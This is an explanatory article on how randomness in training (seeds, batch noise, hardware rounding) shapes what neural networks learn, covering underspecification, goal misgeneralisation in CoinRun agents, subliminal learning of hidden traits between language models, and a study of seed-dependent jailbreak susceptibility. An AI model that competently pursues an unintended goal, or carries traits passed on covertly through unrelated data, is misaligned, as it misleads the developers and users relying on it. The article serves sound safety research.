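# Randomness in neural network training and whether it makes unintended behaviour more likely

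## Where chance enters a training run

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights a little at a time, based on examples or rewards, until the network does well at its task. The procedure uses random numbers at several points, so two training runs with the same code, data and settings usually produce different models. These models tend to score about equally well on inputs like their training data, but they can behave differently on other inputs.

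For most engineers, this randomness makes measurement harder, because a gain of half a percentage point may be luck. AI safety researchers worry that chance could also lead a model to learn a goal its designers did not intend. A large model costs so much to train that its developers usually complete only one full run, so they never see the other models that training might have produced. Researchers disagree about whether chance has that much influence, partly because they mean different things by the question.

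### Weights, loss and the gradient step

The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output on an example is. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

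Computing the slope over a whole dataset at every step would be far too slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead. If a batch holds B examples, and g₁ to g_B are the gradients that those examples give for a weight w, the update is

w_new = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the developer chooses. Every weight in the network moves at once, each by its own gradient.

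If a dataset has four examples whose gradients for one weight are 3, −1, 2 and 0, the average gradient is 1, so a step on the full data would lower the weight by the learning rate, η. The six possible batches of two have average gradients of 2.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. These also average 1, so a random batch gives the right step on average. But a single batch can lower the weight 2.5 times as much as the full data would, or raise it if the batch holds −1 and 0.

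The errors don't cancel over a full pass through the data, even though every example is used, because the gradients depend on the weight and the weight changes after each batch. Suppose the four gradients are w + 3, w − 1, w + 2 and w, which gives the numbers above at w = 0, and let η be 0.1. Starting from w = 0, if the first and third examples form the first batch, the weight goes to −0.25 and then to −0.175. If the same two batches are used in the other order, it goes to 0.05 and then to −0.205.

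In this toy problem the loss has a single lowest point, at w = −1, and both runs would drift towards it. But the loss of a deep network has many low points, and where a run settles depends on where it began (Raschka, 2024, *Machine Learning Q and AI*).

### The sources of chance, one by one

The first source of randomness is the initialisation, the network's weights before training. If these weights were all equal, the units in a layer would receive identical gradients and never come to do different jobs. The software therefore draws each weight at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the number of inputs to the layer, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) describe in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. One common scheme sets the variance to 2/n for n inputs, so with 512 inputs a typical weight starts about 0.06 away from zero.

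Chance also determines the order of the training data. The software shuffles the examples, often again before each full pass (an epoch), and splits them into batches. Training on images usually adds random flips and crops (data augmentation), so chance affects the content of the examples as well as their order.

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a layer's units at each training step, typically between 20% and 80% according to Raschka. This makes the network rely less on any single unit. Not every model uses dropout.

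In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward instead of by example, chance also affects which episodes the agent encounters. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), changing one number changed both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained in. Many algorithms also draw random batches from a store of past experience. Early in training, the agent's moves are partly random and affect what it sees next, so random exploration changes the data it learns from.

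Researchers can vary these sources separately. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes image classifiers trained with separate random streams for initialisation, data order and augmentation. When all three varied, accuracy after a single epoch had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points between runs. Varying only one gave 25–40% less variance, so each source alone produced well over half of the total. If their effects simply added up, each would produce about a third on average. Removing one source of chance therefore removes much less of the variation than one might hope.

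The last source is the hardware. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits a long sum across thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial sums in an order that can change each time. The resulting differences are small; Summers and Dinneen measured one of 0.003% in the output of a single operation.

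### What a seed can and cannot repeat

The random numbers in the first four sources come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. A simple generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 1 then gives 8, 11, 10, 5, and a seed of 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and so the same initial weights, shuffles and dropped units. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, treats the seed as one more setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. According to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), setting the seed makes the outcome repeat exactly if everything else stays the same.

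The seeded sources are repeatable in principle, but only if the developer controls the software and the layout of the machines as well as the seed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip each produce a different random sequence from the same seed, because each has its own generator. With a conventional data loader, changing the number of chips that share the work also changes the batches.

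Hardware nondeterminism is harder to repeat because it has no seed. It arises from the order in which parallel lanes finish, which depends on timing. Summers and Dinneen note that a developer can switch off the nondeterministic operations, which made the library they tested about 15% slower, but cannot replay a particular pattern of nondeterminism. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all other randomness fixed, repeated runs on ordinary processors made identical predictions, while repeated runs on accelerator chips still disagreed on some inputs.

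Removing the nondeterminism on one machine also does not guarantee the same result on another. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware). They trained a language model of about 1.6 billion weights reproducibly, and training on their full cluster was about five times slower than it would have been with optimised standard software. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms.

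Developers can avoid hardware nondeterminism even in frontier training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as fully deterministic. Most developers accept nondeterminism rather than make the trade-offs needed to remove it. When they do, rerunning training from the same seed is almost like using a new seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that same-seed reruns of a language model agreed only slightly more than different-seed runs on which prompts defeat its safety training, with correlations of 0.844 for the same seed and 0.814 for different seeds.

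### Terms for what can go wrong

Randomness in training matters mainly because training data doesn't settle how a model behaves on every input. In-distribution inputs are like those in training, and out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a level with the coin somewhere else is out of distribution, and what the agent does there is its out-of-distribution behaviour.

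Underspecification means that several learned rules fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every training level. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

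Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, outside its training conditions, a goal its designer did not intend. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. If an agent had missed the coin because it bumped into walls, that would have been a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad situations.

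When two rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a network learns. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. Most discussions of chance use the term more narrowly, for the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some of the solutions that fit the data more often than others. For example, a network design might learn colours more readily than shapes, whatever its seed. In this narrower sense, inductive bias sets the probability of each solution, and the seed determines which one a particular run finds.

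Path dependence is the degree to which small changes in the course of training alter how the final model generalises. The definition follows *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. For example, an agent might happen to learn "run to the right" in its first hours of training. Because this already earns the full reward, later training does little to teach it what a coin looks like. Such an accident can last when path dependence is high, but when it is low, runs with different accidents end up generalising in the same way.

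### Different models and different answers

A trained language model usually gives different answers to the same question because the software picks each next word at random, favouring words to which the model assigns a higher probability. Raschka calls this randomness by design. It is easy to confuse with variation between training runs, but the model's weights do not change as it generates an answer.

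Turning off the random picking does not remove all the variation, because the rounding effects described above also occur when a model is in use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that if two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can swap their order, which changes the rest of the text. Even the number of other users' requests the chip is processing at that moment can cause such a difference. Image generators have the same problem, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026).

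Variation between one model's answers and variation between training runs call for different tests. Suppose that every run of some recipe yields a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. Asking any one of these models a thousand questions will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. Now suppose that one run in a hundred yields a model that always gives the harmful answer and the other ninety-nine never do, so that the overall share of harmful answers is the same. If each developer trained one model, ninety-nine in a hundred would see no harmful answers to their thousand questions. They would correctly conclude that their own model doesn't have the fault, but they would learn very little about the next model from the same recipe.

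### Three readings of the question

"Does randomness make unintended behaviour more likely?" can mean asking whether chance makes outcomes vary, whether it raises the average rate of unintended behaviour, or whether it produces rare outliers. People often conflate these questions, but they can have different answers.

If a hundred runs of one training recipe each produced a model that misbehaved in 2% of test situations, the average would be 2%. The average would be the same if half the models misbehaved in 1% of situations and half in 3%, or if ninety-eight never misbehaved and two always did, though those two would be useless or dangerous. Chance can therefore spread the outcomes without changing the average. Showing that chance raises the average requires a comparison, such as the same recipe with less noise. A wide scatter across seeds is not enough, because chance may have made half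 of the models better.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier from 10,000 seeds. The results show how the three quantities look in practice, though for accuracy rather than goals. The average accuracy was 90.02%, the standard deviation was 0.23 points, and the extremes were 89.01% and 90.83%. Picard stresses how easy it is to find an outlier, but his outliers are mostly the ends of a single narrow distribution. His worst and best seeds lie about 4.4 and 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, and 10,000 draws from a normal distribution would reach nearly 4 on each side. A model with a different goal would be another kind of outlier, such as the one agent among 512 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with a preference none of the others shared.

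The spread also depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model) from five seeds per task. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on one task (variance 18.22) and about 0.3 points on another (variance 0.07), so no single figure can describe the effect of the seed across tasks. Five seeds are also too few to reliably reveal a rare outlier on either task.

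Some unintended behaviour depends little on the seed. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained ran past the coin consistently across several training seeds. D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish defects that every identically trained model shares, because training and deployment do not match, from defects that appear only with some seeds. When one model has an unintended goal, retraining with other seeds is the only way to tell which kind of defect it is.

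Using the same seed for every run is a common precaution, but it does less than it seems to. Let p be the share of seeds that, under a given recipe, lead to an unintended goal. A developer who draws a seed at random runs a risk of p. If another developer always uses 42 and her hardware is deterministic, a rerun will give the same result, but she does not know beforehand whether 42 leads to the unintended goal. If 50 seeds in 1,000 are bad and her habit has no connection with what makes them bad, her risk before any test is still 50 in 1,000. Bethard remarks that nobody has an intuitive explanation of why one seed should beat another, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, which examines the popular belief in 42, found no seed that did better across the board.

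A fixed seed does change how failures cluster. Suppose p is 5% and twenty teams train the same recipe on deterministic hardware. With twenty independent seeds, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a bad model. If they all use seed 42, there is a 5% chance that all twenty get one. The expected number of bad models is one in both cases. To get the risk below p, a team has to test the finished model in conditions where the unintended goal would show, and discard the model if it does.

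## How small random differences produce different networks

Changing a single weight by less than ordinary rounding noise can make a training run produce a different final network if the change comes early enough. Training magnifies the difference, and the changed and unchanged networks then settle in different loss basins (connected regions of weights with low training error).

Whether a small difference between two runs grows or fades can depend on when it occurs, as an example with one weight shows. The loss (w² − 1)²/4 is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Two runs start at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no randomness. Near the top of the hump, each step multiplies a run's distance from the top by about 1.1. The runs separate slowly at first, but after 100 steps one is almost at 1 and the other almost at −1. Near either low point,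 each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.8, so the same disturbance would soon fade there.

### Perturbing one copy of a network

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real networks. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At a chosen step they copied the network, slightly perturbed the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end. They trained both on the same batches in the same order, with the same random flips and crops, and used deterministic arithmetic, so without a perturbation the two final networks were identical.

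Earlier experiments of this kind gave the two copies different batch noise from the split onwards. A single nudge is milder, but the researchers can control exactly when it happens and how large it is. One kind of nudge they used, a batch perturbation, points in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch. The other, a Gaussian perturbation, adds bell-curve noise in all directions. They measured the size of each relative to the network's initial weights.

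At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to make the final networks clearly different. A perturbation of that scale to a single weight was also enough, though it is well below the noise from hardware nondeterminism. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125 of 25,000. The learning rate was still rising at that point, so smaller steps can't explain the drop in sensitivity. After the halfway mark, only perturbations of about 10% still produced different networks.

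The gap in the toy problem grows by a constant factor per step, as a simple theory of unstable systems predicts. But Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in real networks, and saw nearly indistinguishable curves for large and small perturbations. They leave open what sets the rate of divergence.

### Measuring how different two networks are

Two networks can differ in their weights and still compute the same function, so Kwok and colleagues measured divergence in four ways. The simplest is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights.

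The second is the loss barrier, which shows how much the loss rises on the way from one network to the other. Let θ_A and θ_B be the full sets of weights, and let α run from 0 to 1. The barrier is

max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

where L is the training loss. In the toy problem, the weights halfway between 1 and −1 have a loss of 0.25 and both ends have a loss of zero, so the barrier is 0.25. Kwok and colleagues tested 11 evenly spaced values of α and treated networks with no barrier as members of the same basin. Their definition covers only the straight path. They cite work suggesting that curved low-loss paths connect most or even all solutions, so a barrier does not show that two solutions are isolated from each other.

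A barrier can also appear between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two hidden units, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative (each outputs zero otherwise). The input weights are 1 and −1, and swapping the units changes them to −1 and 1 without changing the network's output. But averaging the two sets of input weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every x. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so two runs could learn the same function and still have weights that look far apart.

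The third measure is therefore the barrier after reordering. An algorithm searches for the ordering of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's, and the researchers then compute the barrier again. In the ResNet-20 experiments, reordering did not reduce the barriers. Kwok and colleagues argue from this that the networks had learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better search would find a matching order.

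The fourth measure compares the activity in the two networks' last hidden layers when both process the same images. It is an angle that ranges from 0 for matching activity to π/2 for activity with nothing in common. Earlier and larger perturbations produced larger angles. Averaging the two networks' outputs improved accuracy more when the angle was larger, which suggests that the networks made different mistakes. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, did not show this relationship between the angle and the improvement in accuracy.

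All these image classifiers scored between 88% and 90% on test images, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish them. The experiments are strong evidence that small random differences change what a network learns internally, but much weaker evidence about goals, because none of the four measures involves behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

Some training choices reduce this sensitivity. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but even combining these changes did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at initialisation. The paper gives contradictory accounts of batch size, reporting in the main text that larger batches improve stability but in the appendix that they raise the barriers.

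### Fine-tuning from a shared starting point

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same trained weights, which might keep them from diverging. For image classifiers, it mostly did. Kwok and colleagues took a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier. When fine-tuning started instead from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were closer to those of training from scratch.

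Language models were less predictable. For BERT, an older language model, the researchers compared checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability in OLMo, a model with about a billion weights that they fine-tuned on maths problems. The researchers speculate that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained language model clearly don't always end in the same basin.

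### Spread and pull from random batches

In ordinary training, random batches disturb the weights throughout. This spreads the runs around an average path, but it can also shift that path, so that SGD favours some solutions over others. In this way, noise could change the average rate of unintended behaviour as well as how much it varies between runs.

In the four-example problem from the first section, the order of the batches changes where each run ends but doesn't shift the average. The two orders ended at −0.175 and −0.205, and their average, −0.19, is exactly where two steps on the full data would lead. This happens because the differences between the examples' gradients are the same at every value of w.

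In a real network they disagree more in some places than in others. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out what this does to the average run. They proved that SGD's average position after one pass through the data stays close to the path of smooth, noise-free descent on a modified loss:

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η / 4m) · ( ‖∇L₁(w)‖² + … + ‖∇L_m(w)‖² )

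Here L is the ordinary loss, η the learning rate and m the number of batches in one pass. The term ‖∇L_k(w)‖² is the squared length of the gradient on batch k, which is the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights. The added term is called an implicit regulariser because it acts like a penalty but isn't written into the loss.

Suppose training uses two batches, and two low points, A and B, have the same ordinary loss. The batch gradients are 1 and −1 at A, and 3 and −3 at B. Both pairs average zero, so training on the full data could stop at either point. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.025 at A and 0.225 at B, so on average SGD behaves as if B had the higher loss.

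One part of the penalty equals η/4 times the squared length of the full-data gradient, where η is the learning rate. This part doesn't depend on chance and is present even when every step uses all the data. The rest comes from noise and measures how much the gradient varies between batches. For a large dataset, it is proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch size at the same learning rate halves it.

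The proof has several assumptions:

- Every example appears exactly once per pass.
- The learning rate is constant and small, but not so small that its second-order effects vanish.
- The learning rate multiplied by the number of batches per pass is also small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, since a pass usually has many batches.
- The result describes the average over all possible batch orders, so it does not predict where any single run will go.

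Their experiments suggest that the formula is still useful outside these limits. Adding the penalty explicitly to the loss raised the test accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. The best penalty strength was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the formula predicts. In another experiment, they took 16 smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next, which should weaken the penalty according to the formula. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. They conclude that, at least for this model and dataset, the benefit of SGD comes from the systematic pull and not from the scatter between runs.

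The pull's effect on unintended behaviour is less clear. The formula has no term for what the designer wanted, so the pull could favour an intended or an unintended rule, depending on which one makes the batch gradients agree. If two rules fit every training example perfectly, each batch gradient is zero at both solutions, so the penalty is also zero and doesn't distinguish between them. The pull could still affect which solution training reaches, but the formula gives no general reason to expect noise to favour the unintended one.

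### Do networks from different seeds share internal structure?

Subliminal learning can test how much two networks have in common. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. If the student and teacher started from the same base model, the student often begins to name owls as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentions them.

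Cloud and colleagues (2025), who discovered the effect, found that it did not occur between independently initialised models. They attributed this to the numbers carrying traces of the teacher's particular weights, which only a student with similar weights can pick up.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the mathematics in a simpler setting. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has some extra outputs that aren't trained, but they change anyway because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. A student network then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of pure noise, and afterwards recognises digits much better than chance.

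In a simplified version of the argument, with single numbers in place of matrices, the teacher's learning is multiplied by a factor a on its way to the extra outputs and by a factor b on its way into the student's digit outputs. If both networks started from the same weights, a and b are equal and their product a² cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher's skill or doesn't move. If they started from different weights, the product can have either sign, and the student isn't guaranteed to improve. Li and colleagues prove the matrix version for one training step and extend the analysis to several. In their experiments, the student learned the teacher's skill only when both networks started from the same weights.

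Evidence from language models also suggests that accidental structure carries the signal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes weak transfer between different models to a similar cause. Adding a direction associated with the trait to a model's internal activity helped the model predict its own trait-influenced outputs, but helped less reliably with another model's outputs.

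In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found that shared initialisation helps a great deal but is not always necessary. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in initial weights, data order or training text. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

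| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
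| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

The transfer in the "both different" rows is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. 5,010 Pythia students beat every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of random reshufflings of the data. In Pythia, sharing initial weights increased transfer more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the training text increased it at least as much as sharing initial weights, so initialisation isn't the only source of common structure.

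Differences in set-up may explain much of the conflict with the results of Cloud and colleagues, who used chat models. Tang and colleagues used base models, which have had no training in conversation, and measured the exact probability of the animal's name instead of sampling answers. They also tried many training settings and looked for any students that beat all the controls, which can detect effects too rare or too small to show up in an average. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. But the OLMo students showed transfer with almost no such damage.

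The signal may also be simpler in the small models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, and 5–36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a larger chat model's answers, transfer fell sharply. A preference that shows up in number frequencies may be easier for an unrelated model to learn than one that depends on the order of the numbers, though this experiment does not test that directly.

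Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, and transfer worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the list includes the probability of the animal's own name, which gives the student a fairly direct hint. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten or so most likely words and removed animal names, almost no transfer remained from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one. I would therefore give the number-list results more weight as evidence of shared hidden structure.

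Whether researchers find transfer can also depend on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student that could change all its weights freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student restricted to a very simple kind of weight change. These students shared the teacher's base model, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have little in common. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

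While preparing their experiments, Tang and colleagues found something close to the butterfly effect in language model pretraining. They had planned to use published variants of Pythia that supposedly differed only in their initial weights. But after the first training step, the variants' weights matched the original model's exactly, and both were trained on the data in the same order. The main difference the researchers could identify at that point was in the optimiser, which uses a running record of past gradients to adjust each step. The variants' record still included a first gradient computed from the discarded initial weights. Yet after 143,000 steps, the variants were about as far from the original as models trained on the data in a different order.

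The researchers also retrained the original Pythia model with the same seeds and the same version of the training software, but on 8 chips instead of 32. Traits passed between the rerun and the original only about as well as they did between models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

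## The view that chance picks among rules the data cannot tell apart

Training is underspecified when several rules fit the data and the loss does not favour any one of them. On this view, the random seed then determines which rule the network learns, and nobody notices until conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues made a detailed case for this view in 2020.

A model with two weights shows how the random seed, by setting the starting weights, can affect which rule is learned. The model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are measurements from two instruments. In the training data, both measurements always equal y, so any weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly. With a squared loss, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the prediction error times that weight's measurement. Because the measurements are equal, training changes both weights by the same amount at every step.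 A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both have zero training error, but if the second instrument later breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the runs predict 0.7 and 0.2 respectively.

If the starting weights are tiny, however, every run ends close to (0.5, 0.5). The data are as ambiguous as before, but the training method determines the result and the seed hardly affects it. So the argument requires both that several rules fit the data and that the seed substantially affects which one a run finds. The first is easy to establish for most tasks, and the experiments below mainly concern the second.

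Some failures under new conditions happen because the training data favour one rule, not because chance picked among several that fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use them, and training again with a different random seed would not have helped.

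### An epidemic forecast and a random-feature model

One of their simplest examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data can determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, cases grow at 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Yet the standard equations imply that about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second.

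D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two numbers by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting guess for D. Drawing that guess from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. So the way a developer draws the initial numbers can affect how often each solution turns up, and therefore the average rate of bad outcomes.

They also analysed a simplified neural network, the random-feature model:

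f_W(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

Here x is an input with d numbers, and W is a table of random weights with N rows, which training never changes. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ is the list of weights that training fits. When N is larger than the number of training examples, many choices of θ fit the data exactly. The model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also finds if θ starts at zero. Given the data, W is the only remaining source of randomness.

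D'Amour and colleagues analysed the case where the inputs, the network and the dataset all become very large in fixed proportion. In that case, any two independent draws of W give the same error on ordinary test inputs, but the resulting functions are nearly as orthogonal as functions with that error can be. Their outputs have little in common beyond what it takes to reach that error.

They then looked for a change to the inputs that would increase the error of the model with one draw, W₀, but not the error of models with other draws. Adding the same small, suitably chosen vector to every test input roughly tripled the error of the W₀ model and barely changed the error of a model with an independent draw. Simulations with inputs of 80 numbers each matched the theory.

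The result shows that chance alone can leave each model vulnerable to input shifts in its own particular direction, which ordinary testing does not reveal. The researchers chose the vector with full knowledge of W₀, so the result doesn't show that such shifts would occur often.

### Stress tests on image and language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same real network repeatedly with different seeds, checked that the copies scored similarly on ordinary data, and then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe something the ordinary test leaves out.

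In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. The increase depended on how the photos were altered, and on brightened photos the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on unaltered photos was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

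More data and a bigger network didn't remove the problem. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from one checkpoint trained on about 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on photos with altered contrast.

Another experiment measured reliance on gender stereotypes. The researchers pretrained the large version of BERT (340 million weights) from five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they then checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". A model that ignores gender would show no preference. Across the 100 models, the correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from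 0.3 to 0.7, but all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary similarity test.

The pattern was similar when the models had to work out who a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Accuracy and stereotyping were almost unrelated, which suggests that a model can do this task well without relying on the stereotype. Models that shared a pretraining seed also tended to cluster, so twenty fine-tuning runs did not erase the effect of pretraining.

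Five pretraining seeds are a small sample for separating the effect of a training recipe from the quirks of one model. Sellam, Yadlowsky, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) therefore released 25 copies of the smaller BERT in *The MultiBERTs*, each trained with different initial weights and a different data order. Training each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips.

In their case study, Sellam and colleagues test whether a change to the training text meant to counter gender stereotypes reduces bias in a pronoun task. A comparison on a single copy of the model can mislead if bias varies from copy to copy. They therefore draw 25 seeds at random from their list, allowing repeats, resample the test examples in the same way, and recompute the average. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the averages to estimate how uncertain the result is. They report that the method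 can detect effects on gender bias that a single copy might not reveal.

Some apparent differences between seeds are noise from a small test set. Two models with the same true error rate make mistakes on different examples, so one will look better on any particular test. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, accuracy across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences in accuracy between the models.

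D'Amour and colleagues checked for this problem in a classifier of skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between the ten copies than overall accuracy did. Two types stood out. For one, accuracy on random patient groups of the same size often varied as much (p = 0.29). For the other, the difference looked more systematic (p = 0.03), though the researchers call these results exploratory.

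### One hundred BERTs and a word-order test

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a larger divergence. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier layer and the order of the examples.

On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526.

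McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs on which a common shortcut fails. A model can do well on the ordinary data by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. This assumption is wrong for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. On another of the thirty kinds of sentence, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

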